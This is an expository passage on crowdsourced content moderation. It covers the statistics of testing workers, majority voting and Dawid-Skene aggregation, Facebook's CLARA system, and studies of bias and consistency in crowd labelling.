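
If a worker judges nine out of ten pictures correctly, their true accuracy is probably between about 60% and 98%, so the buyer can't tell whether they misjudge two pictures in five or one in fifty. With 90 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, which is good enough for most hiring decisions.

Pass marks have the same problem. On a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions with a 70% pass mark, a worker who guesses at random passes about one time in six. A worker who clicks "fine" every time without looking also passes, with a score of 90%, if nine of the ten pictures are harmless. So the buyer needs a fair number of both harmless and forbidden pictures and has to score the two kinds separately. Five forbidden pictures are too few, because a worker who gets all five right could still have a true accuracy of only 57% on such pictures.

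Longer tests cost the buyer more money because workers answer test questions instead of real ones. The table shows how much of the buyer's spending on each worker goes to testing, assuming a test question costs the same as a real one.

| Real images each worker judges | Share spent on 10 tests | Share spent on 100 tests | Share under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 83% | 17% (4 tests) |
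| 100 | 9% | 50% | 9% (10 tests) |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 3% (31 tests) |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% (100 tests) |

The last column follows a rule of thumb from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They considered workers who estimate quantities such as prices, each with a personal tendency to guess high or low. The buyer uses test items to measure that tendency and then corrects for it. If each worker answers ℓ items, of which *k* are tests, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

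(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Increasing the number of tests, *k*, shrinks the 1/*k* term in the error because the buyer knows each worker's bias better, but it also shrinks ℓ − *k*, the number of useful answers. The error is smallest when *k* is close to the square root of ℓ. Liu and colleagues derived this for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no judgements about photographs. The rule helps a buyer spend a fixed budget well, but it doesn't ensure that the buyer will know much about a worker's skill. A worker who judges 20 images gets four tests under the rule, and even if she passes all four, the lower bound on her accuracy is 51%.

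The cost of testing workers depends more on how many images each one judges than on the size of the batch. The batch of 1,000 images in the previous section, with three workers per image at 1.2 cents each, costs $36 in pay. If six people do 500 judgements apiece, giving each of them 100 tests adds $7.20. If 150 people do 20 apiece, it adds $180, five times the pay for the work itself. Crowd work usually lies between these extremes. In the three large jobs that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest fifth of the workers did about 90% of the tasks, so a buyer can learn a lot about the few who stay but almost nothing about the many who leave early.

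A very small batch gives the buyer little evidence of a worker's skill, because no worker can judge more than 20 images in a batch of 20. To test workers on 100 images, the buyer would also need someone who knows the rules to choose the images and decide the correct answers. That person could judge the 20 real images in a fifth of the time.

### Whether early work predicts later work

If workers were consistent, a buyer could judge them with a short test, because their first few answers would be representative of the rest. Hata and colleagues studied about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk, in which people described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Among people who did at least 100 tasks of one kind, accuracy changed by only about three percentage points on average between the start and the end. The researchers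 had expected fatigue to lower accuracy.

They then tried to predict each worker's accuracy in the last tenth of her work on the question-writing job. Guessing the overall average, 87.8%, for everyone gave a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Using a worker's average over her first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points, and using her first 200 tasks reduced it only to 3.0.

This may not solve the small-batch problem, because the tasks were large. Each one required seven questions with answers on each of two images, so five tasks contained 70 pairs that other workers had checked. That is more than three times the workload of someone who judges 20 photographs. The researchers also tested the prediction only on people who completed at least 200 tasks, or about 13 hours of work, which leaves out everyone who tried the job and gave up. The result helps a buyer with a long job, who can choose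 workers early and then test them less.

In a second experiment, the same team hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions and randomly set the score needed for acceptance at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was about 94% in both groups, but the threshold affected who stayed. When workers could see their score and needed 96%, 200 out of 267 stopped after falling below it. At least on simple tasks, a high threshold therefore works by screening workers out, not by making them more careful. A buyer who wants moderators to understand a difficult rule will have to teach it to them.

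### Carrying a record from one buyer to the next

Buyers can share this testing. If 50 requesters each gave a worker two test questions and the platform kept the results, the next requester would have a record of 100 answers without paying for any of them. This is the best reply to the small-batch problem, and the Level 2 badge shows that a platform can do it. A third party can do it too. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers, approved roughly 100,000 and blocked 65,000. Several of these researchers work for the company.

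Fellow workers can also build the record. Whiting and colleagues set up "guilds" in which crowd workers assessed each other's work, with neither side knowing who the other was. Their ratings tracked workers' true quality more closely than the platforms' existing signals did. Guild assessors have at least looked at the work and judged it, unlike requesters who let the approval deadline pass.

A worker's record is useful only for judging how she will do on similar work. Hata and colleagues found that accuracy was steady within one kind of task but differed between kinds. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) cites research holding that a worker's reputation must distinguish between types of task. A good record of copying totals from receipts shows that a worker reads carefully, because the right answer is in front of her. A survey about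 her opinions has no right answer, so approval shows only that she finished it. To judge whether a post is hate speech, she needs to know how the platform defines it, who is speaking to whom, and what the words mean in that community, none of which she needed for the receipts.

A worker's general record can even mislead the buyer. Some of Rothschild's interviewees treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Suppose most workers on a batch mark a reclaimed slur as hateful, and the one worker from the community that reclaimed it marks it as harmless. She loses the payment and her approval rate falls, so the next buyer's filter is more likely to exclude her even though she understood the post.

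The newer screening services mainly help a buyer establish that a worker is a real person making an honest effort. CloudResearch, which promoted *Connect* in 2026 as a replacement for Mechanical Turk, advertises that the service checks every study for suspicious behaviour, reused devices and AI-written answers. A worker can pass these checks without knowing the dialect a task requires.

A platform could instead keep separate records for each kind of judgement and each language. The buyer would then see relevant evidence, but less of it. A worker might have answered 1,000 test questions for dozens of buyers, but only twelve questions about slurs in Nigerian Pidgin. If she got all twelve right, her true accuracy on such posts could still be as low as 76%.

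## Combining the answers of workers whose skill is unknown

A buyer who can't tell how good each worker is can show the same photograph to several and take the majority answer. Crowdsourcing researchers call this *redundancy*. If it works, the buyer can skip much of the screening, because a group can be reliable even when nobody knows which of its members are. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, then at Yahoo, posed the problem for moderation. A popular site has too much abuse for a few trusted moderators to find, so it has to use ratings from viewers, some of whom are inaccurate or dishonest.

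The argument for redundancy assumes that each worker is right more often than not, that workers' errors are independent, that extra answers are cheap, and that there is a right answer. Independence means that one worker's mistake about a photograph doesn't make other workers more likely to get it wrong. If all four assumptions hold, a buyer can get as close to certainty as the budget allows without learning anything about individual workers. Moderation meets some of these conditions much better than others.

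### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that each of *n* workers, an odd number, has the same probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers out of *n*. With three workers at 80%, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the same result for juries in 1785.

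| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Majority voting improves accuracy far more when workers are good than when they are mediocre. If each worker is right 60% of the time, it takes about forty workers for the majority to be right more than 90% of the time. If each is right less than 50% of the time, every additional pair of workers makes the majority less accurate.

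A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker. If one worker is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 82% of the time. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that a few very accurate workers can have the correct answer and be outvoted by the rest. The buyer would do better to ask the best worker alone, but doesn't know who that is.

It is reasonable to assume that workers are right more often than not about most pictures on a dating site. But the assumption has to hold for each post, and a high average over the whole batch doesn't guarantee that. Workers who get 80% of a batch right may still misread most of the posts that contain a reclaimed slur. If they do, adding more workers makes the majority vote on those posts more likely to be wrong.

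Extra answers cost little money, at least for a small batch. At the lowest rate on Amazon Augmented AI, using three workers instead of one for 1,000 images added $24 in pay. If the workers were right 80% of the time, this produced 96 more correct decisions, at 25 cents each. Going from three workers to five would add another $24 and produce only 46 more correct decisions, and the service allowed no more than three workers.

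A buyer can cut the cost by asking two workers first and a third only if they disagree. The outcome is the same as with three votes, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each worker is right 80% of the time, the buyer pays for an average of 2.32 answers per image, a saving of more than a fifth, but disputed images take longer.

### When few posts break the rules

Most posts break no rule, so a worker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what happens to users. If 50 of 1,000 posts violate the rules, a worker who is right 90% of the time on both violating and harmless posts removes 45 of the violating posts and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two-thirds of her removals are therefore mistakes. Three such workers deciding by majority vote remove about 49 posts correctly and 27 wrongly.

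| Rule for removing a post | Violating posts removed, of 50 | Harmless posts removed, of 950 | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker decides | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Majority of three | 49 | 27 | 65% |
| Majority of five | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| All three must agree | 36 | 1 | 97% |

Nearly all the wrongful removals under a majority of three come from split votes. On average, 38 posts are removed by two votes to one, and only 12 of those break the rules. Two workers rarely make the same mistake about a harmless post, but there are so many harmless posts that this happens more often than a single worker missing a violation. A site that cares most about wrongful removals could therefore remove posts only when all three workers agree, but this would leave up 14 violating posts instead of one or two.

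The problem gets worse as violations become rarer. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that violations often make up less than 0.1% of content at Meta. If three workers, each 90% accurate, decided by majority vote on posts picked at random from such a service, they would remove about 29 harmless posts for every violating one. Queues of reported or high-scoring posts contain a far larger share of violations, which is one reason to have people review only those posts. Even when Meta only wants to measure how common violations are, it uses a classifier to pick out likely ones, because a random sample would contain too few.

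### Mistakes that workers share

All these figures assume that workers make errors independently. Suppose instead that half of each worker's mistakes on the 950 harmless posts are slips and the other half come from posts that would mislead anyone. Each worker is still 90% accurate, but a majority of three now removes about 55 harmless posts instead of 27. Hiring more workers eliminates the slips but leaves the roughly 48 posts that everybody misreads.

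*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compares votes with known correct answers in six sets of crowd labels. For small photographs of animals and vehicles with three answers each, the workers averaged 82.1% and the vote was right 91.2% of the time. Three independent workers at that level would produce a correct majority 91.5% of the time. In another set, workers judged whether one statement followed from another and averaged 83.6%. Ten independent workers at that level would produce a correct majority about 99% of the time, but the actual vote was right 89.3% of the time. On a task of sorting music into genres, the vote (69.7%) did worse than the average worker (73.3%).

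Shared mistakes probably explain part of the shortfall. Another part may come from the averages, which count a worker who gave five answers as heavily as one who gave hundreds. Moderation includes both easy pictures and difficult sentences, so a buyer who trusts the formula will be about right on some posts and badly overconfident on others. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues at Facebook observed that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the task (*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, 2020).

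Buyers can add to the problem by grouping items together. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research on the bias that arises when one worker answers several items in a group. If every worker sees the same ten pictures on one page, a mild picture next to nine extreme ones may look harmless to all of them.

Workers can also share a prejudice, and majority voting can then widen the gap between groups even while it reduces the number of mistakes. If each worker wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts by speakers of one dialect and 20% of everyone else's, a majority of three wrongly flags 35% and 10%. Both groups lose fewer posts, but the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 25. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on how large such gaps can become. It concludes that when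 workers' biases point the same way and the crowd is small, a majority vote is "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". In the paper's simulation, voting amplified the gap with fewer than 15 workers, and moderation usually uses three.

### Estimating skill from the answers themselves

A majority vote counts everyone equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to give better workers more weight without knowing a single correct answer. They were concerned with patients' medical records, which contain errors of measurement that nobody can check against the truth. Applied to posts that either violate a rule or don't, their method works like this:

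1. Guess the truth about each post from the votes. If two workers out of three flagged it, start with a probability of two-thirds that it violates the rule.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and use them to estimate each worker's error rates. There are two per worker, one for missing violations and one for flagging harmless posts. Estimate the overall share of violating posts at the same time.
3. Go back to the posts and recalculate each probability, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.
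4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

For the third step, let π be the share of posts that violate the rule, *s* the share of violating posts that a given worker flags, and *t* the share of harmless posts that she clears. The calculation starts with the odds π/(1 − π) that a post violates the rule and multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *t*) for each worker who flagged the post and by (1 − *s*)/*t* for each worker who cleared it.

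Suppose one worker is right 95% of the time on both violating and acceptable posts, and two others are right 60% of the time. The better worker flags a post and the other two clear it. If half the posts in the queue are violations, the odds that this one is a violation are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1. That is an 89% chance, so the better worker's answer outweighs the other two. If only 5% of posts are violations, the same three answers give a 31% chance, and the post should stay up. The method accounts for both unequal skill and the rarity of violations, which a simple vote ignores.

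Dawid and Skene's method estimates workers' skill from their answers alone, using patterns of agreement. A worker who usually agrees with the others on clear posts gets a high estimate, which gives that worker's answers more weight on posts where opinion splits. But the answers would fit equally well if everyone were usually wrong and every "violates" really meant "fine", a symmetry that Wullschleger and colleagues note in models of this kind. Starting from the majority vote selects the version in which most workers are usually right. The method therefore still depends on that assumption. It also depends on workers making errors independently, because it can't distinguish three workers who share a prejudice from three skilled workers who agree.

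A more practical difficulty is that a small batch provides little data about each worker. Suppose 150 workers judge 20 images each, giving three answers for each of 1,000 images, and 50 of the images are violations. The violations receive 150 answers, an average of one per worker. The method must estimate from that one answer how often a worker misses violations, even though it isn't certain which images are violations. The number of error rates grows quickly with more categories, because a rule with *K* possible answers requires *K*(*K* − 1) per worker, or 20 for five categories. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, which means that it treats chance patterns in the data as facts about the workers.

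A buyer can instead estimate one overall accuracy per worker, which takes less data. This is a poor choice for moderation, because a single figure can't show that a worker who clicks "fine" on everything never catches a violation.

Experiments have had mixed results. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item, each from a different worker, and Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by six to seven percentage points. That advantage fell by about half when the simulation left out workers who were deliberately wrong.

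Singer and colleagues got the opposite result on 5,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with a median of four ratings each. The majority vote did better than weighting workers by estimated skill, even when the researchers calculated error rates from the correct answers. They attributed this to raters being mostly reliable and often having labelled only a few comments. Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, likewise found that most of the sophisticated methods do worse than a simple vote when items have five or more answers and most workers are good. The methods did help when items had three answers or fewer, or when workers were unreliable. Small-batch moderation seems to fit those conditions, but buyers usually have too few answers from each worker to estimate skill.

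Dawid and Skene's method also has trouble with workers who have specialised knowledge. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case with two types of item and two groups of workers, each expert on one type and ignorant of the other. In that case, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially, but the error of Dawid and Skene's method cannot. The method gives each worker a single pair of error rates, so if a worker knows the slurs in Nigerian Pidgin but not those in Tamil, the pair will be wrong for one of the languages.

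### How Facebook used the method

By 2020 Facebook was using a system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters) to combine the decisions of its own reviewers. Like Dawid and Skene's method, CLARA estimates how common each kind of violation is, each reviewer's pattern of errors and the true label of each item. It also uses scores from machine-learning classifiers, treating each classifier as an additional reviewer.

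The result is a decision with a level of confidence, and Facebook asked for another review only when that confidence was too low. This refines the practice of calling in a third worker to settle a disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues report that in live use it needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. The technical paper, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues' *CLARA* (2020), adds that the estimates of violation rates stayed accurate when reviewer quality changed.

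The saving is believable, but Facebook measured it on its own system, and its published curve of the trade-off between cost and accuracy used simulated correct answers and simulated mistakes. The method most needs a long record for each reviewer, and a company that employs or contracts thousands of reviewers has those records. Facebook could also spread the engineering work over an enormous number of decisions. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that quality methods that take substantial time to set up don't suit one-time jobs.

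Theodon, the later system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, lets a reviewer's error rates vary with the classifier's score instead of assuming she is equally accurate on every post. She can be nearly perfect on posts with very high scores and much less accurate on those with middling scores, where the classifier is unsure. Meta typically had three labels or fewer per item, too few to estimate the item's difficulty, so the score served as a substitute. On public datasets, Theodon scored 1–4% higher than the best existing methods on a standard measure of how well predictions pick out true positives. That gain is modest given how much complexity the method adds, and a buyer without a classifier cannot use it.

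### When the votes become the truth

A platform that uses the same workers repeatedly can learn from their past answers, giving each worker more of the kinds of post she has judged correctly and fewer of the kinds she has judged wrongly. In moderation there is often nobody to say which answers were right, so the platform treats the workers' combined answer as the correct one. *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation* (Keswani, Celis and colleagues, 2023) analyses the effects of doing this.

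In one model, each post is about one of two groups of people. A share *a* of the workers, more than half, is biased against the first group. These workers always judge posts about the second group correctly, but judge posts about the first correctly only half the time. The remaining workers have the reverse bias. The platform begins by picking one worker at random for each post. Its accuracy is *a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) on the second group and (1 − *a*) + 0.5*a* on the first, a gap of *a* − 0.5. If 70% of workers are biased against the first group, the platform gets 85% of posts about the second group right and 65% of posts about the first.

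Training on the answers doesn't reduce this gap. With one worker per post, her answer is the final label, so she always agrees with it and the platform rewards her whether she was right or wrong. When the platform picks a fair worker, it shifts future posts towards people like her, which improves accuracy on the first group. It picks biased workers more often, but each time it shifts posts towards them by a smaller total amount. Keswani and colleagues show that these opposing shifts cancel exactly on average.

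Their proof covers only one worker per post. If three workers picked at random vote on each post, accuracy in the same example rises to 94% and 72%, and the gap widens from 20 points to 22. But the majority is now right about the first group often enough that fair workers agree with it more than biased workers do, so training could gradually favour the fair workers. This depends on the biased workers guessing at random. If they tend to make the same mistake, the majority is wrong and the platform penalises the people who were right. Keswani and colleagues simulated a similar case with three workers, each perfect in one area and only 20% accurate in the other two. Existing training methods got 41% to 50% of the labels right.

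Scoring people against the majority may also change how they answer. In September 2022 Twitter, now X, began scoring the volunteers who rate Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to posts, by whether they agreed with the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, ratings also became less closely tied to the rater's own viewpoint. Elon Musk took over the company that October, so the scoring may not account for the whole shift. Crowd workers whose requester rejects minority answers have more reason to guess what the others will say, because they lose pay, while these volunteers risked only a privilege on the site. When workers guess this way, their votes are no longer independent.

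### Matching workers to posts

Keswani and colleagues address this problem by starting with a rough estimate of which content each worker is likely to judge well. The platform gives each worker a similarity score for each kind of content. A worker might score high, for example, if she belongs to the group that a comment targets or speaks its author's dialect. At first the platform chooses workers mainly by these scores. In the better of the two versions, called Smooth-Matching, the scores count for less as the platform sees more answers. In the simulation with three specialists, this raised the share of correct labels to 90%, even with fairly unreliable similarity scores.

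The test on real data used about 25,500 news comments that mentioned gay or transgender people, African Americans or neither. Around 1,000 crowd workers had labelled them. About a third of the workers were gay or transgender, a third were African American and a third were neither, and each of these three sets gave every comment five labels. The task was to detect attacks on somebody's identity, which made up 12% of the comments. The researchers measured success by the probability that the system ranks a random attack above a random harmless comment, where 0.5 is chance.

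Smooth-Matching scored 0.62 and the older methods 0.60 when the standard was the majority opinion of a separate, general group of annotators. It scored 0.71, against 0.64 to 0.66 for the older methods, when the standard was the majority opinion of the five labellers from the group that the comment targeted. The larger improvement is partly a result of the test's design, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, because the system could choose the same people who set the standard, and choosing them would raise the score even if they had no special insight. The smaller improvement doesn't have this flaw, but it is only 0.02, and the simpler version of the remedy did slightly worse than the older methods on that standard, so the evidence for matching is encouraging at best.

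One-off hiring rules out matching workers to posts by background. The platform has to follow the same workers' answers over time and know their backgrounds, which Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting through a questionnaire when moderators join. A buyer with one batch gets whoever accepts the task. The buyer could put the questions in the task itself, but that would mean asking strangers about their race and sexuality for a job that pays a cent or two, with no way to check the replies. The buyer would also have to know which group each post targets before choosing a worker, so a person or a program would have to judge that first.

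### Disagreement for good reason

Everything so far assumes that a right answer exists. For a rule against visible genitals it nearly always does, so if two workers disagree, one of them has made a mistake. But under rules about hateful speech, workers may disagree without either being careless. Labellers from different groups disagreed, for example, about whether one of the news comments, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", was toxic. They may have imagined different speakers, or differed about how much weight to give the possible harm.

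A platform could define the right answer as what its policy team would decide, which is fair for enforcement because somebody has to settle what the rule means. The workers' majority is then only a guess at the team's view, and if nobody has explained that view to the workers, a larger majority is no evidence of a better guess.

Majority voting also discards information about disagreement. A comment on which fifteen people split eight to seven gets the same label as one on which all fifteen agree, so a classifier trained on the winning labels cannot tell which comment was contested. Shin and Schoenauer-Sebag studied this problem in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, which covers training a classifier for "marginally abusive" tweets, where close splits are to be expected. They describe the lost information as significant.

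Weighting workers by estimated skill can make matters worse, because it counts disagreement as error. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that such estimates may be biased against people who hold valid minority views. If a worker reads reclaimed slurs as harmless and most others don't, Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that she misses violations, and will then give less weight to her answers on ordinary threats too.

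Some methods keep a score for each possible answer instead of choosing one. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) tested one such method, CrowdTruth, on four tasks, and it matched the reference labels better than majority voting did on all of them. On a medical task, however, the two were about equal when the reference included only experts' labels.

However a dating site combines its workers' votes, it must still either show a photograph or take it down. But if it records how the vote split, and not only the winning label, it could send an eight-to-seven case to someone who knows the community concerned, or show the split to whoever hears the appeal.

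## How accurate and consistent crowd decisions are

A crowd's decisions can be good in three ways. They can be accurate, meaning that they match the platform's written rules. Researchers check this by comparing workers' answers with experts' answers. They can be consistent, so that a photograph would get the same verdict whichever workers saw it. And they can be fair, so that no group of users loses far more harmless posts, or gets far less protection, than the others.

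Crowd decisions can be consistent but inaccurate, and even decisions that are both consistent and accurate can affect one community more than others. Suppose a platform's rules allow reclaimed slurs, but every worker takes them for insults. The workers all agree, but they are wrong under the rules, and all the mistakes affect one community. If the platform bans the words outright, the same answers become accurate, but that community still loses more harmless posts than any other.

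### Matching the written rules

Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, tried to replicate how companies hire on-demand workers for a small batch while knowing little about their skill. They hired Americans on Mechanical Turk without requiring any record of past work, and told them that a real website was banning political content. Each worker judged ten tweets, including two repeats to test consistency. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some workers answered only "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's official policy. Two of the researchers had already decided which tweets were political.

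On average, 77% of the tweets that a worker called political were political, and workers identified 72% of the political tweets. Flipping a coin would have given 60% and 50%. Workers who could see Twitter's policy were right more often when they called a tweet political (79%, against 73% without it), but they didn't identify more of the political tweets. Small differences in this experiment deserve caution because the published sample sizes are inconsistent. The paper reports on 468 of 627 workers, but 190 withheld consent after learning of the deception, which leaves at most 437.

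Hate speech is harder to judge. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers judge tweets directed at seven authors, journalists and activists. Every worker had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, a filter much like those that requesters commonly set. Two of the researchers also labelled the tweets, and a colleague who specialises in anti-discrimination law settled their disagreements. The three considered 50 of the 140 test tweets hateful, most of them misogynistic.

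Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hateful or not, then judged another 15 with fuller instructions, which described five kinds of hate speech and gave examples.

| | Hateful or not | Five kinds of hate speech, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets missed | 50% | 25% |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 28% | 50% |
| Answers that matched the experts | 64% | 59% |

In the first round, the workers matched the experts no more often than if they had marked every tweet harmless. In the second, they missed far fewer hateful tweets but flagged nearly twice as many harmless ones. The researchers take the drop in missed tweets as a sign that clear instructions and examples matter, but the fuller instructions seem to have made workers readier to see hate speech without making them better at recognising it. The form may have contributed, since it offered five ways to call a tweet hateful and only one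 to call it harmless. Workers also struggled to identify the kind of hate speech. When the experts had labelled a tweet as a threat or violent abuse, only 9 of 38 answers put it in that category, so a platform that relied on the category to find urgent cases would have missed most of them.

Part of the difficulty came from the task itself. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other workers while they did similar labelling, and all nine found it hard to judge a tweet without the surrounding conversation or any information about the sender. One looked up unfamiliar words on Urban Dictionary.

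*Towards Effective Crowd-Powered Online Content Moderation* (2020), which also had crowd workers moderate tweets, is more hopeful and calls crowdsourcing "a promising solution". It found a strong relationship between a tweet's sentiment and how suitable workers thought it was for public media. That relationship could lead to mistakes, because an angry post about being mistreated and an abusive post may both sound negative, while a rule against abuse covers only the abusive one.

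A small group with more preparation did much better. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues recruited eight German speakers on Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and kept six after a 50-comment test. The workers checked comments on German parties' TikTok accounts for hostility towards immigrants, which they had to distinguish from criticism of immigration policy. An expert who couldn't see their answers judged 120 of the comments and agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. Marking every comment harmless would have scored roughly 78% on the full test set, because only about a fifth of its comments were hostile. A platform could reasonably accept unanimous answers from a group like this and have its specialists review the rest.

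Lay crowds have had some success at fact-checking, a task related to content moderation. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and Rand in which people across the political spectrum trusted mainstream news sources more than partisan ones. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings of public statements with the verdicts of two professional fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check. Workers generally matched the professionals about equally well whether they rated truth on a scale of three, six or a hundred levels. They seemed to have trouble separating PolitiFact's "False" from its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", much as crowds have trouble telling kinds of hate speech apart. A platform that only wants to know whether a claim is false does not need that finer distinction.

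Content is harder to judge when it is new. *Moderating with the Mob* tested ordinary people on 135 articles within 24 hours of publication, before fact-checkers could have corrected them. These crowds were of limited use, particularly when their members knew little about politics. Moderation is more like this test than like rating old statements, because most posts reach moderators before anyone has written about them.

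### Agreement among workers

Two workers can agree by luck. If each flags 10% of posts at random, they will give the same answer 82% of the time, mostly by passing the same harmless posts. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If our two workers agreed on 91% of posts, their kappa would be 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it can also be used when each worker judged only some of the posts.

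In the experiment on misogynistic tweets, alpha was about 0.15 in both rounds, so the verdict on a tweet depended heavily on which workers saw it. Agreement was similarly low in Hakimi and colleagues' first trial, where workers answered a single question that combined a comment's topic, target and tone, and kappa was 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. In the rounds that followed, alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49. The new questions, which cost almost nothing, probably account for much of the improvement.

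Trained annotators don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowd workers do. Hakimi and colleagues cite an earlier project on German TikTok comments in which trained annotators reached a kappa of only 0.40. In their own study, workers agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics and on 56% to 69% of those about the most contested ones.

In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) compared how experts and crowd workers judged whether comments from forums that Reddit had banned inappropriately targeted a person or group. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between pairs of experts, who were the three researchers themselves, and 0.36 between pairs of the five crowd workers. But the crowd's majority verdict agreed with the experts' joint verdict at 0.58, the same as the average between two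 experts. This is good evidence for pooling answers, though the comparison slightly favors the crowd, because joint verdicts are steadier than one person's and so agree more easily.

The crowd did worst on questions that required following the conversation. The experts scored 0.65 and the crowd 0.14 on whether a comment targeted a participant in the conversation. The two groups were much closer on whether a comment targeted someone's disability, which is often clear from a single word.

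### Larger batches, longer pages, less disagreement

The largest body of evidence on consistency is the marketplace data that Jain and colleagues obtained. They had no correct answers to check against, so they measured how often two workers gave different answers to the same question about the same item. A disagreement score of 0.1 means that one pair in ten disagreed. They then took one feature at a time, split about 2,300 kinds of task into two groups by that feature, and compared the groups' median scores.

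| Feature of the task | Median disagreement | Median disagreement in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Items in a typical batch | 0.169 (fewer than 56) | 0.086 (56 or more) |
| Words on the task page | 0.147 (466 or fewer) | 0.108 (more than 466) |
| Prominent examples | 0.128 (none) | 0.101 (at least one) |
| Boxes for typing an answer | 0.160 (at least one) | 0.102 (none) |

Batch size showed the widest gap. Suppose a task asks yes-or-no questions and its workers are all equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Two of them disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) if each is right with probability *p*. A score of 0.169 then corresponds to workers who are right about 91% of the time, and 0.086 to about 95.5%. The workers on small batches would be making twice as many mistakes. Real workers also make some of the same mistakes, which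 this measure counts as agreement.

Jain and colleagues suggest two explanations. Workers may improve as they go through a large batch, or large batches may attract better and more serious workers. The median time per task was also shorter in larger batches, at 136 seconds compared with 230, which fits the first explanation. But when Hata and colleagues followed individual workers on Mechanical Turk, the workers got faster with practice while their accuracy hardly changed. This makes the second explanation more likely, at least for simple tasks. A third possible explanation is that large batches have better-designed tasks, because a company about to buy 50,000 answers has good reason to test its instructions first.

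Any of these would produce the same correlation, and Jain and colleagues did not run an experiment that could separate them. The comparison also covers every kind of work on the marketplace. When the researchers looked at particular kinds, workers disagreed much less in larger batches of web research tasks, but batch size made no significant difference for rating tasks. Flagging a photograph at a glance is more like rating than web research, so batch size may matter little for simple image moderation. It could matter more for hate speech, where workers have a long rule to learn.

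The result for instructions has the same limits. Jain and colleagues counted every word in the page's code, including questions and answer options, so a higher word count didn't always mean longer instructions. Page length made no significant difference to rating tasks. In the comparison of tasks with and without examples, only 76 kinds of task had examples.

### What workers receive to learn the rules

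Crowd workers and vendor-employed moderators both work from written rules, but they get different help in learning them.

| | Crowd worker | Vendor-employed moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whatever is on the task page, sometimes with examples | The platform's extensive internal guidelines |
| Training | Reading that page, and perhaps taking a qualification test | Job training, often limited |
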